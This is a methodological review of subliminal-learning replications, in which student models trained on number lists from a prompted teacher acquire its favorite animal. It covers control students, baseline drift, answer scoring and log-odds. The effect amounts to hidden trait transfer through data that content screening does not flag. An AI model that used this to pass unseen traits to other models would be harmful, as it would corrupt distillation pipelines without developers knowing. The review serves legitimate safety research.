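# Control students and baseline drift in replications of subliminal learning

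## The number-sequence experiment and the comparison it needs

Subliminal learning is an effect in which a language model picks up a trait of another model by training on text unrelated to the trait. In the standard demonstration, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers. A second copy of the same model trains on those lists and then names the owl as its favorite animal more often than before. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which was published in *Nature* in 2026. It drew attention because developers often train models on the output of other models, a practice known as distillation, and screening that output for unwanted content will not flag a list of numbers.

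The apparent size of the effect depends on what the second copy is compared with, and the follow-up studies do not all use the same comparison.

### One run, step by step

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the experiment with the original code, and their settings are typical. One of their starting points is Qwen2.5-7B, a model with roughly seven billion adjustable numbers, or weights, that anyone can download. This is the base model, from which everything else in the run descends.

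The experimenters create the teacher by giving the base model a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message. The prompt begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" and continues in the same way. This does not change the model's weights.

The experimenters then ask the teacher to continue a sequence of numbers. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) list 378, 232, 489 and 550 and ask for more random three-digit numbers. The wording and starting numbers vary, with about 640,000 possible combinations by their count. Van der Weijden and colleagues collect 30,000 replies of up to ten numbers each.

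A language model writes one token (a word, or a piece of a word or number) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The sampling temperature sets how random the draw is. At 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Below 1, it picks the most likely tokens more often, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. The experiment normally uses a temperature of 1.

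A filter then removes every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, for instance, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) keep only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with the same separator throughout. Van der Weijden and colleagues cut the remaining replies to 10,000 so that every teacher contributes the same amount of data. Other studies use anywhere from 7,500 replies, in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026), to 100,000, in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026).

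The remaining numbers look almost exactly like those from a teacher with no favorite animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues compared numbers from a panda-loving Qwen teacher with numbers from the same model without the panda prompt. Both sets had the same peaks, mostly at numbers with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at telling the two sets apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stronger classifier might find more differences, but most of what a student can learn from these lists seems to be the same whichever teacher wrote them.

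The experimenters then fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specific dataset. The training program goes through the examples in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the recorded replies more probable. The examples contain the requests and replies but not the prompt about owls. With 66 examples per batch and three passes through the data, the program makes about 450 adjustments. The resulting model is the trait student.

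Most of these studies do not adjust all the weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

B is a matrix with r columns, A is a matrix with r rows, and α scales the addition. The rank, r, sets how many numbers are trained. For a weight matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. According to Nief and colleagues, the original experiments on downloadable models used rank 8. Van der Weijden and colleagues kept that rank.

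In such a run, the teacher's replies are sampled at random, and training starts the LoRA addition from random values and shuffles the examples. A seed is a number that makes random choices like these repeatable. The dataset seed fixes the replies, and the training seed fixes the starting values and the order of the examples. Van der Weijden and colleagues made one dataset per animal and trained five students on it, each with a different training seed, whereas Nief and colleagues usually drew six datasets.

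Finally, the experimenters ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. The student's naming rate for owls is the share of those 5,000 answers that name the owl.

### The original results

The best-known number from the original paper is for owls. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, restate it as a 48-percentage-point rise over "baseline" in how often students of an owl-loving teacher picked the owl. Nief and colleagues report that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which the original team fine-tuned through the company's online service. It was much less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B, where the trait carried over only for cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

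OpenAI never published the details of its fine-tuning procedure, and van der Weijden and colleagues report that fine-tuning is no longer offered for the GPT-4.x models. Replications therefore have to use mostly downloadable models, where the original effect was less consistent. Some of the effects they find are only a few points, small enough to be easily confused with something else.

It is also unclear what "baseline" means. In Gisler and colleagues' own experiments it is the model with no fine-tuning, so the 48 points are probably a comparison with the base model too. The original design included a better comparison. Van der Weijden and colleagues describe its second student, which trained on data from a model without the trait, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a trait-free control dataset that the original team generated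 with the untuned model.

### What the student would have answered anyway

Testing whether a teacher's preference for owls caused the student's preference requires asking what the same student would have answered if its teacher had had no trait.

Comparing the trait student with the base model cannot show whether the teacher's love of owls changed the student's favorite animal. The student differs from the base model in two ways, because it was trained for several hundred rounds on number lists and those lists came from an owl-loving teacher. Only the teacher's preference is of interest. But training on thousands of terse lists could easily change how a model replies to a request for a one-word answer, whoever wrote the lists, and its favorite animal might change too.

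Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem in a related setup, where a student writes its own text and learns from the scores of a judge model that prefers some animal. The student also changes for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. It learns the format, its output becomes more concentrated on what was already typical, and random sampling adds further changes. Kim and Choi trained students in pairs, under judges with different favorite animals. The change shared by both students in a pair varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the signal from the animal. Those ratios come from a different training method and can't be assumed to hold for number lists, but the same reasoning applies. Yanagisawa and colleagues fine-tuned on number lists from teachers without a trait and found that naming probabilities still changed. They concluded that changes after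 trait training should be compared with changes after trait-free training.

Nief and colleagues' results for cats may show the same thing. Their base model named the cat in 9.5% of answers. After training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, students named it in 39.0% of answers at rank 8 but only 1.2% at rank 256. The teacher's love of cats probably did not cause the drop at rank 256. More likely, training at that rank shifted the answers towards other animals for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference. Because the comparison is with the base model, we cannot tell from these figures whether that explanation is right, or how much of the rise at rank 8 came from the teacher's love of cats.

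What the question calls for is a control student. The experimenters send the same kinds of number requests to the base model with no owl prompt, which makes it an unmodified teacher. They apply the same filter, keep the same number of replies, fine-tune another fresh copy with the same settings and ask it the same 50 questions. As Gisler and colleagues argue for their own version of this design, any side effect of the data pipeline or the fine-tuning then falls on both students equally, and the difference between them isolates the teacher's preference. (There are other kinds of control student, which rule out other explanations.)

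### Three differences

Let *b* be the rate at which the base model names some animal, *c* the control student's rate and *t* the trait student's. The table below lists three differences between these rates under separate names. Its last column uses an invented example in which the base model names the owl in 5% of answers, the control student in 9% and the trait student in 11%.

| Difference | Definition | Invented example |
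|---|---|---|
| Raw shift | *t* − *b* | 11 − 5 = 6 points |
| Baseline drift | *c* − *b* | 9 − 5 = 4 points |
| Transmission effect | *t* − *c* | 11 − 9 = 2 points |

The raw shift is always the sum of the other two, because the control student's rate cancels:

*t* − *b* = (*c* − *b*) + (*t* − *c*)

In the invented example, the owl prompt accounts for 2 points of the 6-point rise in the naming rate, and the other 4 would have appeared with any teacher. Someone who compared the trait student only with the base model would attribute all 6 to the prompt.

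Drift can also hide an effect. Suppose the control student in the same example had fallen to 1% and the trait student had stayed at 5%. The raw shift would be zero and the experiment would look like a failure, even though the owl prompt made a difference of 4 points. Both kinds of error are likely in a study of many animals. If every answer names exactly one animal, the naming rates add up to 100%, so a control student that drifts towards some animals must drift away from others. Raw shifts will then overstate the prompt's effect for the first group and understate it for the second.

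The split also works on other scales, as long as all three rates use the same one. Van der Weijden and colleagues compare their two students by log-odds, the logarithm of the probability ratio between naming the animal and not naming it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how much higher the log-probability of the target answer is than in a control student.

Subtracting the control student's rate adds noise. The base model is fixed, so its naming rate can be measured as precisely as needed by asking enough questions. A control student depends on one random dataset and one random training run, and a second control student would come out somewhat different. If trait students and control students vary equally and independently from run to run, the difference between one of each is about 1.4 times as noisy as the trait student's rate alone. A single pair of students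 is therefore weak evidence for a small effect. Training several of each and comparing the averages reduces the noise. The extra work is modest because one set of control students can be used to measure drift for every animal, by searching the same 5,000 answers for owls, cats and wolves.

Even so, papers differ in whether they compare trait students with the base model or with a control student. Hadley and Gultepe use the change relative to the base model, the raw shift, as their main measure. Amjith and colleagues similarly report that students of a cat-loving teacher name a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, against 8% for the original model. Tang and colleagues instead define transfer as the trait student's probability of naming the animal minus that of a matched control student, which is the transmission effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee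 and colleagues, 2026) shows students of a teacher with a neutral system prompt alongside its trait students. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also trains a student on a neutral teacher's numbers, but uses it to check a measurement of the model's internal activity.

The choice of baseline hardly matters for the largest effects. When van der Weijden and colleagues replaced animals with politicians, a Qwen control student answered "Donald Trump" about 0.06% of the time and the trait student about 78%. No plausible drift could produce that gap. The choice matters more for small effects. Gisler and colleagues, whose teachers paraphrased sentences instead of continuing numbers, found that students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf 2.1 points more often than control students did. If they had compared those students only with the base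 model, a drift of two points could have roughly doubled or erased that difference.

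## How a one-word favorite-animal question is scored

The raw shift, the baseline drift and the transmission effect are all differences between naming rates, so they depend on what the experimenters count as naming the animal. The question asks for one word, but students also reply with whole sentences, a similar species or the model's own name, and the studies differ in how they score these replies.

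### Fifty wordings and a text search

Most replications reuse the original paper's 50 wordings of the question, such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?" and "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Using many wordings guards against a result that depends on a single phrase. Van der Weijden et al. and Nief et al. collect the usual 5,000 answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) uses 1,000, or 20 per wording.

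If the true rate is 10%, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points with 5,000 independent answers and about 0.9 with 1,000. This measures only the randomness in sampling one student's answers, not how much a second student would differ. More answers to the same 50 wordings also wouldn't show how the student would respond to a new one.

All three groups sample at temperature 1, but many models also discard unlikely tokens before each draw by default. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that the default for Qwen2.5-7B keeps at most the 20 most likely tokens, and of those only enough to cover 80% of the probability. Feng and colleagues leave their model's default rule on. With an 80% cutoff, an animal outside the top 80% never opens an answer, even if the model gives it a probability of 1%, and the probabilities of the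 animals inside rise by up to a quarter. Two laboratories can therefore get different rates from the same model at temperature 1 if they use different discard rules.

A program then searches each answer for the animal's name. Nief and colleagues count an answer if it contains the target string, such as "cat". This kind of search can count the wrong animal, because "beagle" contains "eagle", "stallion" contains "lion" and "dragonfly" contains "dragon". (Van der Weijden and colleagues test dragons and dragonflies as separate traits.) It can also miss plurals such as "wolves", which does not contain "wolf". Feng and colleagues avoid both problems by accepting only whole words, in the singular or plural.

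Near misses are harder to score than exact matches. Nief and colleagues report that students of wolf-loving teachers often answer "wolverine", which a search for "wolf" does not find, and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often like bees. They leave open how to score such answers.

Hu and colleagues score answers using a list of synonyms. For cats, they also accept "kitten", "kitty" and "feline". They accept six words for dogs, including "pooch" and "hound", but only "panda" for pandas. A longer list can only raise a rate, so the rates for dogs and pandas are not quite comparable, and neither are rates from two studies with different lists. Most of the increase cancels out in the transmission effect if the experimenters score both students with the same list.

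The test works well for a model that answers normally. Hu and colleagues gave the base model the teacher's system prompt and asked it the questions. The model named the target animal in 98% of answers, averaged over cat, dog, eagle and owl, compared with 5% under Qwen's default system prompt.

### The probability of the opening word

Sampling is a roundabout way to learn a probability that the model has already computed. Yanagisawa and colleagues read it off directly. They list the ways in which an answer could begin with the animal's name. For the dragon there are four: "dragon" and "Dragon", each with and without a space in front. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split such a variant *v* into several tokens v₁, v₂ and so on. Its probability after question pᵢ is a product:

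P(v | pᵢ) = p(v₁ | pᵢ) × p(v₂ | pᵢ, v₁) × …

If the first token has probability 0.10 and the second has probability 0.90 once the first is in place, the variant has probability 0.09. Yanagisawa and colleagues add up the variants and average over the N = 50 questions:

P(animal) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ P(v | pᵢ)

The result has no sampling noise, so it can measure very rare answers. In Qwen2.5-7B before any fine-tuning, the probability of answering "raven" was 0.03%. At that rate, 5,000 sampled answers would contain one or two ravens on average, far too few to detect a doubling.

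Yanagisawa and colleagues' formula counts only the opening of an answer. Nief and colleagues give "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of what a cat student may say. A text search finds the cat in that answer and in "My favorite animal is the cat," but the formula gives neither any credit. If fine-tuning on terse number lists makes students more or less likely to answer with a bare word, the probability of opening with the animal's name will change even if the favorite animal does not. The formula can also overcount. If a tokenizer splits "dragonfly" into "dragon" and "fly," the formula would count "dragonfly" as "dragon."

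Their figures for owls and oxen are oddly similar, which may also be an effect of tokens. Before fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-3-8B gives the owl 4.80% and the ox 4.79%. Qwen2.5-7B gives them 1.66% and 1.61% before training on random numbers, and 2.57% and 2.56% after. It would be strange for oxen to be as popular as owls in two unrelated models and to gain by almost the same amount. Both figures may mostly reflect a shared first token, such as a capital O, though multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer should have separated the two animals. I would not put much weight on these figures until someone has checked this.

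Feng and colleagues avoid the problem of the opening by writing the start of the student's reply themselves, for instance "My favorite animal is the". They then measure the probability that the animal's name comes next, averaged over eight such openings. This probability changes earlier in training than the sampled rate, and it can rise even when sampled answers never name the animal.

Amjith and colleagues found a clear case in which the sampled rate and the log-probability disagree. They trained students on numbers from teachers whose system prompt said that they hated owls or the color crimson. These students named the owl as their favorite in 0% of sampled answers and crimson in 3%, compared with 9% and 65% for students of teachers that loved owls or crimson. The sampled rate alone suggests that the students picked up nothing from their teachers, or perhaps only the dislike. Yet they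 gave both answers a higher log-probability than the base model did, so the owl had become more likely, though still too unlikely to appear in the sampled answers.

The choice of measure may also affect conclusions about training settings. Nief and colleagues found that the share of answers naming the animal fell at high LoRA ranks. In Amjith and colleagues' students, the gain in log-probability hardly fell, from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. In natural logarithms, those gains make the answer about 48 and 31 times as likely. The two groups used different models, so the measure is only one possible explanation for the disagreement.

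The probability of "owl" could also rise on the favorite-animal question because fine-tuning made the word slightly more likely everywhere. Tang and colleagues check for this by measuring the same probability after arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, where an animal would be a very unnatural continuation. If the probability rises there too, the student has probably become more likely to say the word in general, rather than acquired a favorite animal.

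### Multiple choice

A third kind of test gives the student a fixed list of answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, rewrote the 50 questions with five lettered options: phoenix, cat, penguin, panda and lion. Cat, lion and panda were the traits in their experiments. They added phoenix and penguin as distractors so that only a clear preference would stand out. They measured the probability of each option, rescaled the five probabilities to sum to one, and averaged over the questions.

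They also used this test to compare students from the original number experiment with a control student. One summary is the win rate, the share of questions on which the trait student gives the target option a higher probability than the control student does. It was 96% for cat, 88% for panda and 60% for lion. With 50 questions, the standard error for lion is about 7 percentage points, so 60% is hard to distinguish from chance. The win rate also doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a student that was ahead by a tenth of a percentage point on every question would score 100%.

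Multiple choice avoids the problems with synonyms and openings, but it cannot detect a preference for anything outside the list. If training on numbers makes the student favor dragons, the test shows only how the remaining probability is divided among the five options. Rescaling also hides bad answers, because a student that gave 1% of its probability to the five letters and 99% to nonsense would still get five numbers that sum to one.

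Students may also favor a letter instead of an animal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that can process pictures. Each of its 1,200 questions shows one picture each of a dolphin, wolf, lion, otter, elephant and panda, and asks something like "Which image would you keep?" Every animal appears equally often in each position from A to F, so a student that always answered "A" would choose each animal one time in six. A separate set of 3,600 questions tests whether the student recognizes the animals. Without this check, a student that could not tell an otter from a dolphin might appear to have no preference.

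### Answers that name no animal

Students do not always answer the open question, a problem that multiple choice hides. Van der Weijden and colleagues had another model, Llama-3.1-8B, sort the responses into four groups. Valid answers name one animal, as requested, and refusals decline to state a preference. The third group holds responses that do neither clearly, including those in which the student talks about its trait outside the requested format. The fourth holds responses for which the sorting failed.

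In Qwen2.5-7B, about 99% of answers to the animal question were valid for both the base model and the control students, compared with about 50% for the trait students. Nearly all the rest fell into the third group.

The control students went through the same number training and still gave valid answers, so number training in general can't explain why the trait teachers' students gave fewer. Something in the trait teachers' numbers caused the loss, which makes it an effect of the teacher's prompt. The naming rate does not measure this effect.

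Feng and colleagues describe a similar failure. Many of their students answer the favorite-animal question with "Qwen", although they mention the target animal in replies to everyday questions. The word comes from the default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." Feng and colleagues warn that one-word questions can miss most of the transfer when only the exact target word counts. To exclude training settings that produce broken text, they keep only those at which at least 90% of answers are prose, but a student that meets this standard can still answer "Qwen".

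With so many invalid answers, the naming rate depends on what the experimenters divide by. In the invented example below, each student gives 1,000 answers, and every invalid answer is "Qwen".

| | Control student | Trait student |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 990 | 500 |
| Valid answers that name the owl | 99 | 100 |
| Invalid answers | 10 | 500 |
| Naming rate over all answers | 9.9% | 10.0% |
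| Naming rate over valid answers | 10.0% | 20.0% |

The transmission effect is 0.1 points over all answers and 10 points over valid answers. The first figure correctly describes how often the student says "owl", but it counts "Qwen" the same as another animal. Using the second figure means assuming that the 500 lost answers would have been divided among the animals like the 500 that remain, which may be false. If "Qwen" mostly replaced answers that would have named a panda, the owl's share of the valid answers would double without any increase in the student's preference for owls. If the student had named an animal every time, its rate for owls could have been anywhere from 10% to 60%.

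Now suppose that 300 of the 500 invalid answers were rambling answers about loving owls. A text search over all answers would count them and give a rate of 40%, while the rate over valid answers would stay at 20%. The rate over all answers can therefore be lower or higher than the rate over valid answers, depending on what the invalid answers contain. Van der Weijden and colleagues report how often the target appears in the response, and they note that off-task responses could inflate or deflate the rates. We can't tell which happened from their 50% figure alone. We would need the naming rate within each of their groups.

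Refusals can also shift rates. When van der Weijden and colleagues asked about politicians, the Qwen base model and control students refused 20–25% of the time, and the trait students refused less. If a politician gets 8% of the valid answers, that is 6% of all answers when 25% are refusals and 8% when none are. The politician's rate over all answers would then rise by 2 points with no change in the student's preference.

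### The system prompt changes the starting rate

The model always receives the question inside a chat template, a fixed wrapper of text around each message, and usually with a system prompt. If the experimenters supply no system prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gets its default one. Nief and colleagues tested whether students need the same system prompt in training and in the test. They trained students on numbers from teachers with a preference for wolves, using the default Qwen prompt, a version that begins "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI", or an empty prompt. Then they asked each student for its favorite animal under all three.

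The table gives the lowest and highest wolf rates across LoRA ranks from 2 to 256. Bold marks the cases where the two prompts match.

| Prompt in training | Asked under Qwen prompt | Asked under empty prompt | Asked under ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | **1.0–50.4%** | 10.7–13.1% | 15.5–19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.3–1.0% | 10.8–13.3% | **17.9–97.9%** |
| Empty | 1.6–2.6% | **11.4–19.9%** | 15.5–19.1% |

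Nief and colleagues give a single baseline for wolves, 8.9%. Relative to that baseline, students with mismatched prompts appear to gain 7 to 11 points under the ChatGPT prompt, as if part of the effect had survived the change of prompt. Under the Qwen prompt, they appear to lose 6 to 9 points, as if their teacher had been biased against wolves.

Outside the bold cells, how often students name wolves depends almost entirely on the test prompt. Under the empty test prompt, students trained with the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts differ by at most 0.6 points at any rank. Under the ChatGPT test prompt, the two mismatched groups differ by at most 1.6 points. These results would fit a simpler explanation, that the model names wolves about 1–2% of the time under the Qwen prompt, 12% under the empty one and 18% under the ChatGPT one, regardless of the teacher's favorite animal.

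Yanagisawa and colleagues provide some outside support. They report 2.39% for the wolf in Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning, probably under the default prompt. This is close to the mismatched rates in the Qwen column and far from 8.9%. Their measure covers only the start of the answer, so the similarity isn't proof.

So the mismatched rows differ from each other because their starting rates differ. The effect also seems to disappear, or nearly disappear, when the prompts do not match. At rank 8, students that had the ChatGPT prompt both times named the wolf in 97.9% of answers, about 80 points more than mismatched students under the same prompt. The gap was about 48 to 50 points at rank 32 with the Qwen prompt both times, and about 7 points at rank 8 with the empty prompt both times. Nief and colleagues' conclusion that a mismatch largely removes the effect therefore holds, but 8.9% is the wrong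 number to subtract.

A small effect could remain. All of these students trained on numbers from wolf-loving teachers, so an effect that raised every mismatched rate by a point or two would not show in the table. The mismatched rates under the empty and ChatGPT prompts rise by about 1 to 4 points at middle ranks and then fall again, which might be such an effect. Testing the base model under each prompt would give the starting rates, and testing control students under each prompt would show whether any rise above those rates comes from the teachers' preference for wolves.

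When an effect is smaller, the wrong baseline can reverse its sign. Nief and colleagues' baseline for eagles is 4.7%. At rank 16, students of eagle-loving teachers that had the ChatGPT prompt both times named the eagle in 7.1% of answers, an apparent gain of 2.4 points. But the mismatched students named it in 11.9% and 10.5% of answers at that rank under the same prompt. The students with matching prompts were therefore about 4 points less likely to name the eagle than the mismatched students.

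The same caution applies to the apparent fall in the cat rate from 9.5% to 1.2% at rank 256. Mismatched students named the cat between 0.3% and 4.4% of the time under the Qwen prompt, and Yanagisawa and colleagues measured 1.70% before fine-tuning. If the starting rate under the Qwen prompt is about 2%, the rate hardly fell at rank 256, and its rise to 39.0% at rank 8 was about 37 points rather than 29.5. But it is also possible that 9.5% is right and that training on numbers makes students name cats less often under every prompt, and the published rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

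Comparisons between prompts need similar care. Nief and colleagues report that replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the default prompt raised the highest wolf rate from 50.4% to 75.8%. Some of that increase may come from a different starting rate under the Claude prompt. Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by using the default prompt in both training and testing and by also running every test on the untrained model.

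### Percentage points and log-odds

Even with two clean rates, there is more than one way to compare them. Subtracting gives percentage points. Van der Weijden and colleagues compare log-odds instead. With *t* and *c* again as the trait student's and the control student's rates, the log-odds ratio is

ln [ t/(1 − t) ÷ c/(1 − c) ]

A score of zero means that the control and trait students name the target equally often, and a negative score means that the trait student names it less often. In the Trump case, the control rate c was about 0.06% and the trait rate t was about 78%. The odds, c/(1 − c) and t/(1 − t), are 0.0006 and 3.5, so the trait odds are about 5,900 times the control odds. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 8.7 with these rounded rates, and van der Weijden and colleagues give about 8.6.

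The effect in this case is very large on either scale, but the two scales can rank effects in opposite orders. The second and third rows below are invented.

| Case | Control student | Trait student | Difference | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 0.06% | 78% | 77.9 points | 8.7 |
| Rare name | 0.02% | 0.40% | 0.4 points | 3.0 |
| Common name | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 0.8 |

In a set of 5,000 answers, the rare name goes from one mention to 20, a change that nobody talking to the student would notice. Yet its log-odds ratio is more than three times that of the common name, which gained about 50 times as many percentage points.

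Log-odds are also unstable when the control rate is tiny. A control rate of 0.06% in 5,000 answers is three mentions of Trump. With one mention the log-odds ratio would be 9.8, and with six it would be 8.0, while the difference in percentage points would barely change. With no mentions the ratio would be infinite, and analysts would have to add a small number to the counts to get a finite value.

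Percentage points have the opposite weakness, because they hide changes in rare answers. For example, the log-probability of the owl rose in Amjith and colleagues' students of owl-hating teachers, while their sampled rate was 0%. Log-odds or log-probabilities are probably better for checking whether a teacher's numbers changed the student at all, while percentage points are better for checking whether the student now behaves differently.

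The difference matters most when a study compares kinds of traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude from log-odds ratios that preferences for politicians transmit more strongly than preferences for animals. They deliberately included politicians whom the models rarely name, along with some named often and some in between. Lower starting rates could therefore explain part of the gap between the categories, but they can't explain a student that names Trump in 78% of its answers.

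## Whether naming an animal shows a preference for it

Suppose the scoring is sound and a trait student names the owl more often than a control student does. The student may now prefer owls. It may only have become more likely to answer "owl" to any question about animals, including which one it hates. Or it may have shifted towards birds of prey in general, so that it also names the hawk and the eagle more often. All three changes would raise the owl's naming rate on the favorite-animal question.

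The usual system prompt tells the teacher both to love owls and to think about them all the time, which makes liking owls hard to separate from having them in mind. Some studies don't try to separate the two. Hadley and Gultepe, for example, define a preference as the share of answers that contain the animal's name.

### Teachers that love, think about or hate the animal

Amjith and colleagues point out that earlier studies of preferences used teachers that favored the trait, so those studies can't show whether the student picks up the teacher's attitude or only its topic. They therefore wrote two more kinds of system prompt. They told the hating teacher that it thinks about owls all the time, that owls are its least favorite animal, and that it should imbue its answers with hatred for them. They told the think-about teacher that owls are "always on your mind" and gave it no attitude toward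 them.

The base model is Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes text and images. The think-about prompt covered owls and the color crimson, and the hating prompt covered owls, crimson and cats. The main comparison used three students per teacher. The table gives the share of sampled answers that name the trait.

| Question | Trait | Base model | Students of loving teacher | Students of hating teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
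| What animal do you love? | Cat | 8% | 42% | 39% |
| What animal do you hate? | Cat | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Favorite animal | Owl | – | 9% | 0% |
| Favorite color | Crimson | – | 65% | 3% |

When asked what they love, the students of the cat-hating teacher named cats 39% of the time, almost five times as often as the base model and only 3 percentage points less often than the students of the cat-loving teacher. If they had learned to dislike cats, they should have named them less often than the base model did. Someone who saw only the 39% figure would conclude that their teacher had loved cats.

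The 20% on the hate question is the average of three students, which named a cat in 60%, 0.4% and 0% of their answers. So the teacher's hatred showed up in one student's answers. Because students of the same teacher differed this much, the gap between 42% and 39% means very little.

Crimson showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 65% and 3%. The wording of the question does not explain the contrast between traits, because the difference between owl and cat students remained when Amjith and colleagues swapped the "favorite" and "love" questions. Whether the attitude shows in sampled answers seems to depend on the trait, and nobody could have predicted the crimson result from the cat result.

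The log-probabilities look more uniform. On favorite questions, the rise already noted for students of the owl-hating and crimson-hating teachers was 1.6 to 3.7, which makes the answer roughly 5 to 40 times as likely. On questions about what the student hates, the trait's log-probability rose for every owl and crimson student, whichever of the three teachers it had. Training on an owl-lover's numbers therefore made a student more likely to name the owl as the animal it hates. That is hard to explain as liking and easy to explain as having owls in mind. (These comparisons are with the base model, so some of the rise could be baseline drift.)

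A teacher can also pass an animal on to a student without having any attitude toward it. In one experiment in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, the teacher was prompted to keep the word "lion" in mind without mentioning it. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible number rather than from sampled lists. It was then about 220 times as likely to continue "The word I have in mind is" with "lion" as a control student, whose teacher had a matching instruction that named no animal. The student was not asked for its favorite animal.

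### Whether the student picked up the hatred

Amjith and colleagues found evidence in the students' weights that students of the cat-hating teacher learned something about hatred as well as "cats". They scored 12,688 English words by how much of the student's LoRA update pointed along the base model's internal representation of each word. For students of loving teachers, the trait itself usually scored highest. In a version of the test that used all the model's layers, "disgusting" scored highest for all 19 students of hating teachers, including the three cat students. It did not score highest for any of the 30 students of loving teachers or for any of ten control students.

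The students therefore picked up the negative tone, even where their answers to "What animal do you love?" showed no sign of it. It is less clear that they connected it to the animal. For 18 of the 19 students, a phrase such as "hate owl" scored above "love owl", but a student that had picked up hatred and owls separately could produce the same ranking. The student that named cats as hated in 60% of its answers had evidently connected the two, while the two students that almost never gave such answers perhaps had not.

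### Pictures of cats from a teacher that hates them

Amjith and colleagues also tested the same students without using one-word answers. They showed them unrelated pictures, such as landscapes and clouds, and measured how far the students' internal representations of those pictures had moved towards the trait. A score of 0% means no movement, and 100% would mean that the representations had moved as far as the distance between those of, say, photos of other animals and photos of cats.

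The 30 students with an animal or color trait moved 5.44% towards their trait on average. To find out whether number training alone has this effect, the team trained five control students, one per training seed, on numbers from an unmodified teacher. These moved an average of −0.08% towards the same six traits. An average near zero could hide drift towards some traits and away from others, but all 30 trait students also moved towards their trait when measured from the control student with the same seed. Baseline drift is therefore negligible for this measure, and nearly all of the raw shift is a transmission effect. This doesn't carry over to naming rates, which may drift even when picture representations do not.

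The picture shift was about the same for owl and crimson students whether the teacher loved the trait, thought about it or hated it. The shift measures the topic but doesn't seem to measure the teacher's attitude toward it.

The researchers also used cat students as the text encoder of an image generator, the part that converts a written request into a form the generator can use. The loving teacher's students raised the share of cat pictures by 16.5 points for requests such as "An animal I love." and by 25.2 points for requests such as "The animal I hate the most." The hating teacher's students raised it by 7.8 and 15.1 points. A student that had specifically learned to love cats should not produce more of them when the request is for a hated animal. The hating teacher's effect was weaker for both kinds of request, which suggests a weaker signal about cats rather than a reversed one.

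### Shifts towards related animals

The near misses in Nief and colleagues' results, wolverines for wolves and bees for dragonflies, suggest that a student can acquire something broader than the target animal, but the two may have different explanations. Bees and dragonflies are both insects, and their names look nothing alike. Wolverines are not close relatives of wolves, but "wolverine" and "wolf" start with the same three letters, so the student may have become more likely to start the word "wolf" and then finished it differently. It would help to know how often control students answer "wolverine".

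*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* tests for wider shifts. Each of 30 teachers loves a different animal, and each student is scored on all 30 animals by how much the log-probability of that answer rose from the base model. The animals form six groups of five related ones. Ten combinations of model and training data give 300 students. In 241 of them, at least one other animal gained more than the teacher's own, and in 173 an animal from the same group did.

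The teacher's animal usually doesn't gain the most, but it does gain more than drift alone would predict. If the teacher had no influence and all 30 students in a combination shifted in exactly the same way, the same animal would gain the most in every student. Another animal would then beat the teacher's own in 29 cases out of 30, or 290 out of 300, and a member of the same group would beat it in 240. The actual counts are well below both figures.

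Comparing related animals with unrelated ones gives better evidence of a group shift. The analysis first subtracted each student's average gain and each animal's average gain across all 30 students, to remove any drift the students shared. The remaining gain was higher, on average, for animals related to the teacher's than for unrelated ones. The same held for cities and colors, in all 30 combinations tested, and remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Each student had only one training seed, though, and the details varied by model. When two models trained on numbers, their gains for individual pairs of animals had a typical correlation of only 0.13, compared with 0.46 for averages over groups.

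Hadley and Gultepe expect less order than this. They argue that a teacher's prompt changes its numbers through accidental connections in the weights, so a lion-loving teacher and a tiger-loving teacher won't necessarily produce similar numbers. A modest tendency for related animals to gain together is compatible with that argument, but it counts against the stronger idea that the link between animals and numbers is pure noise.

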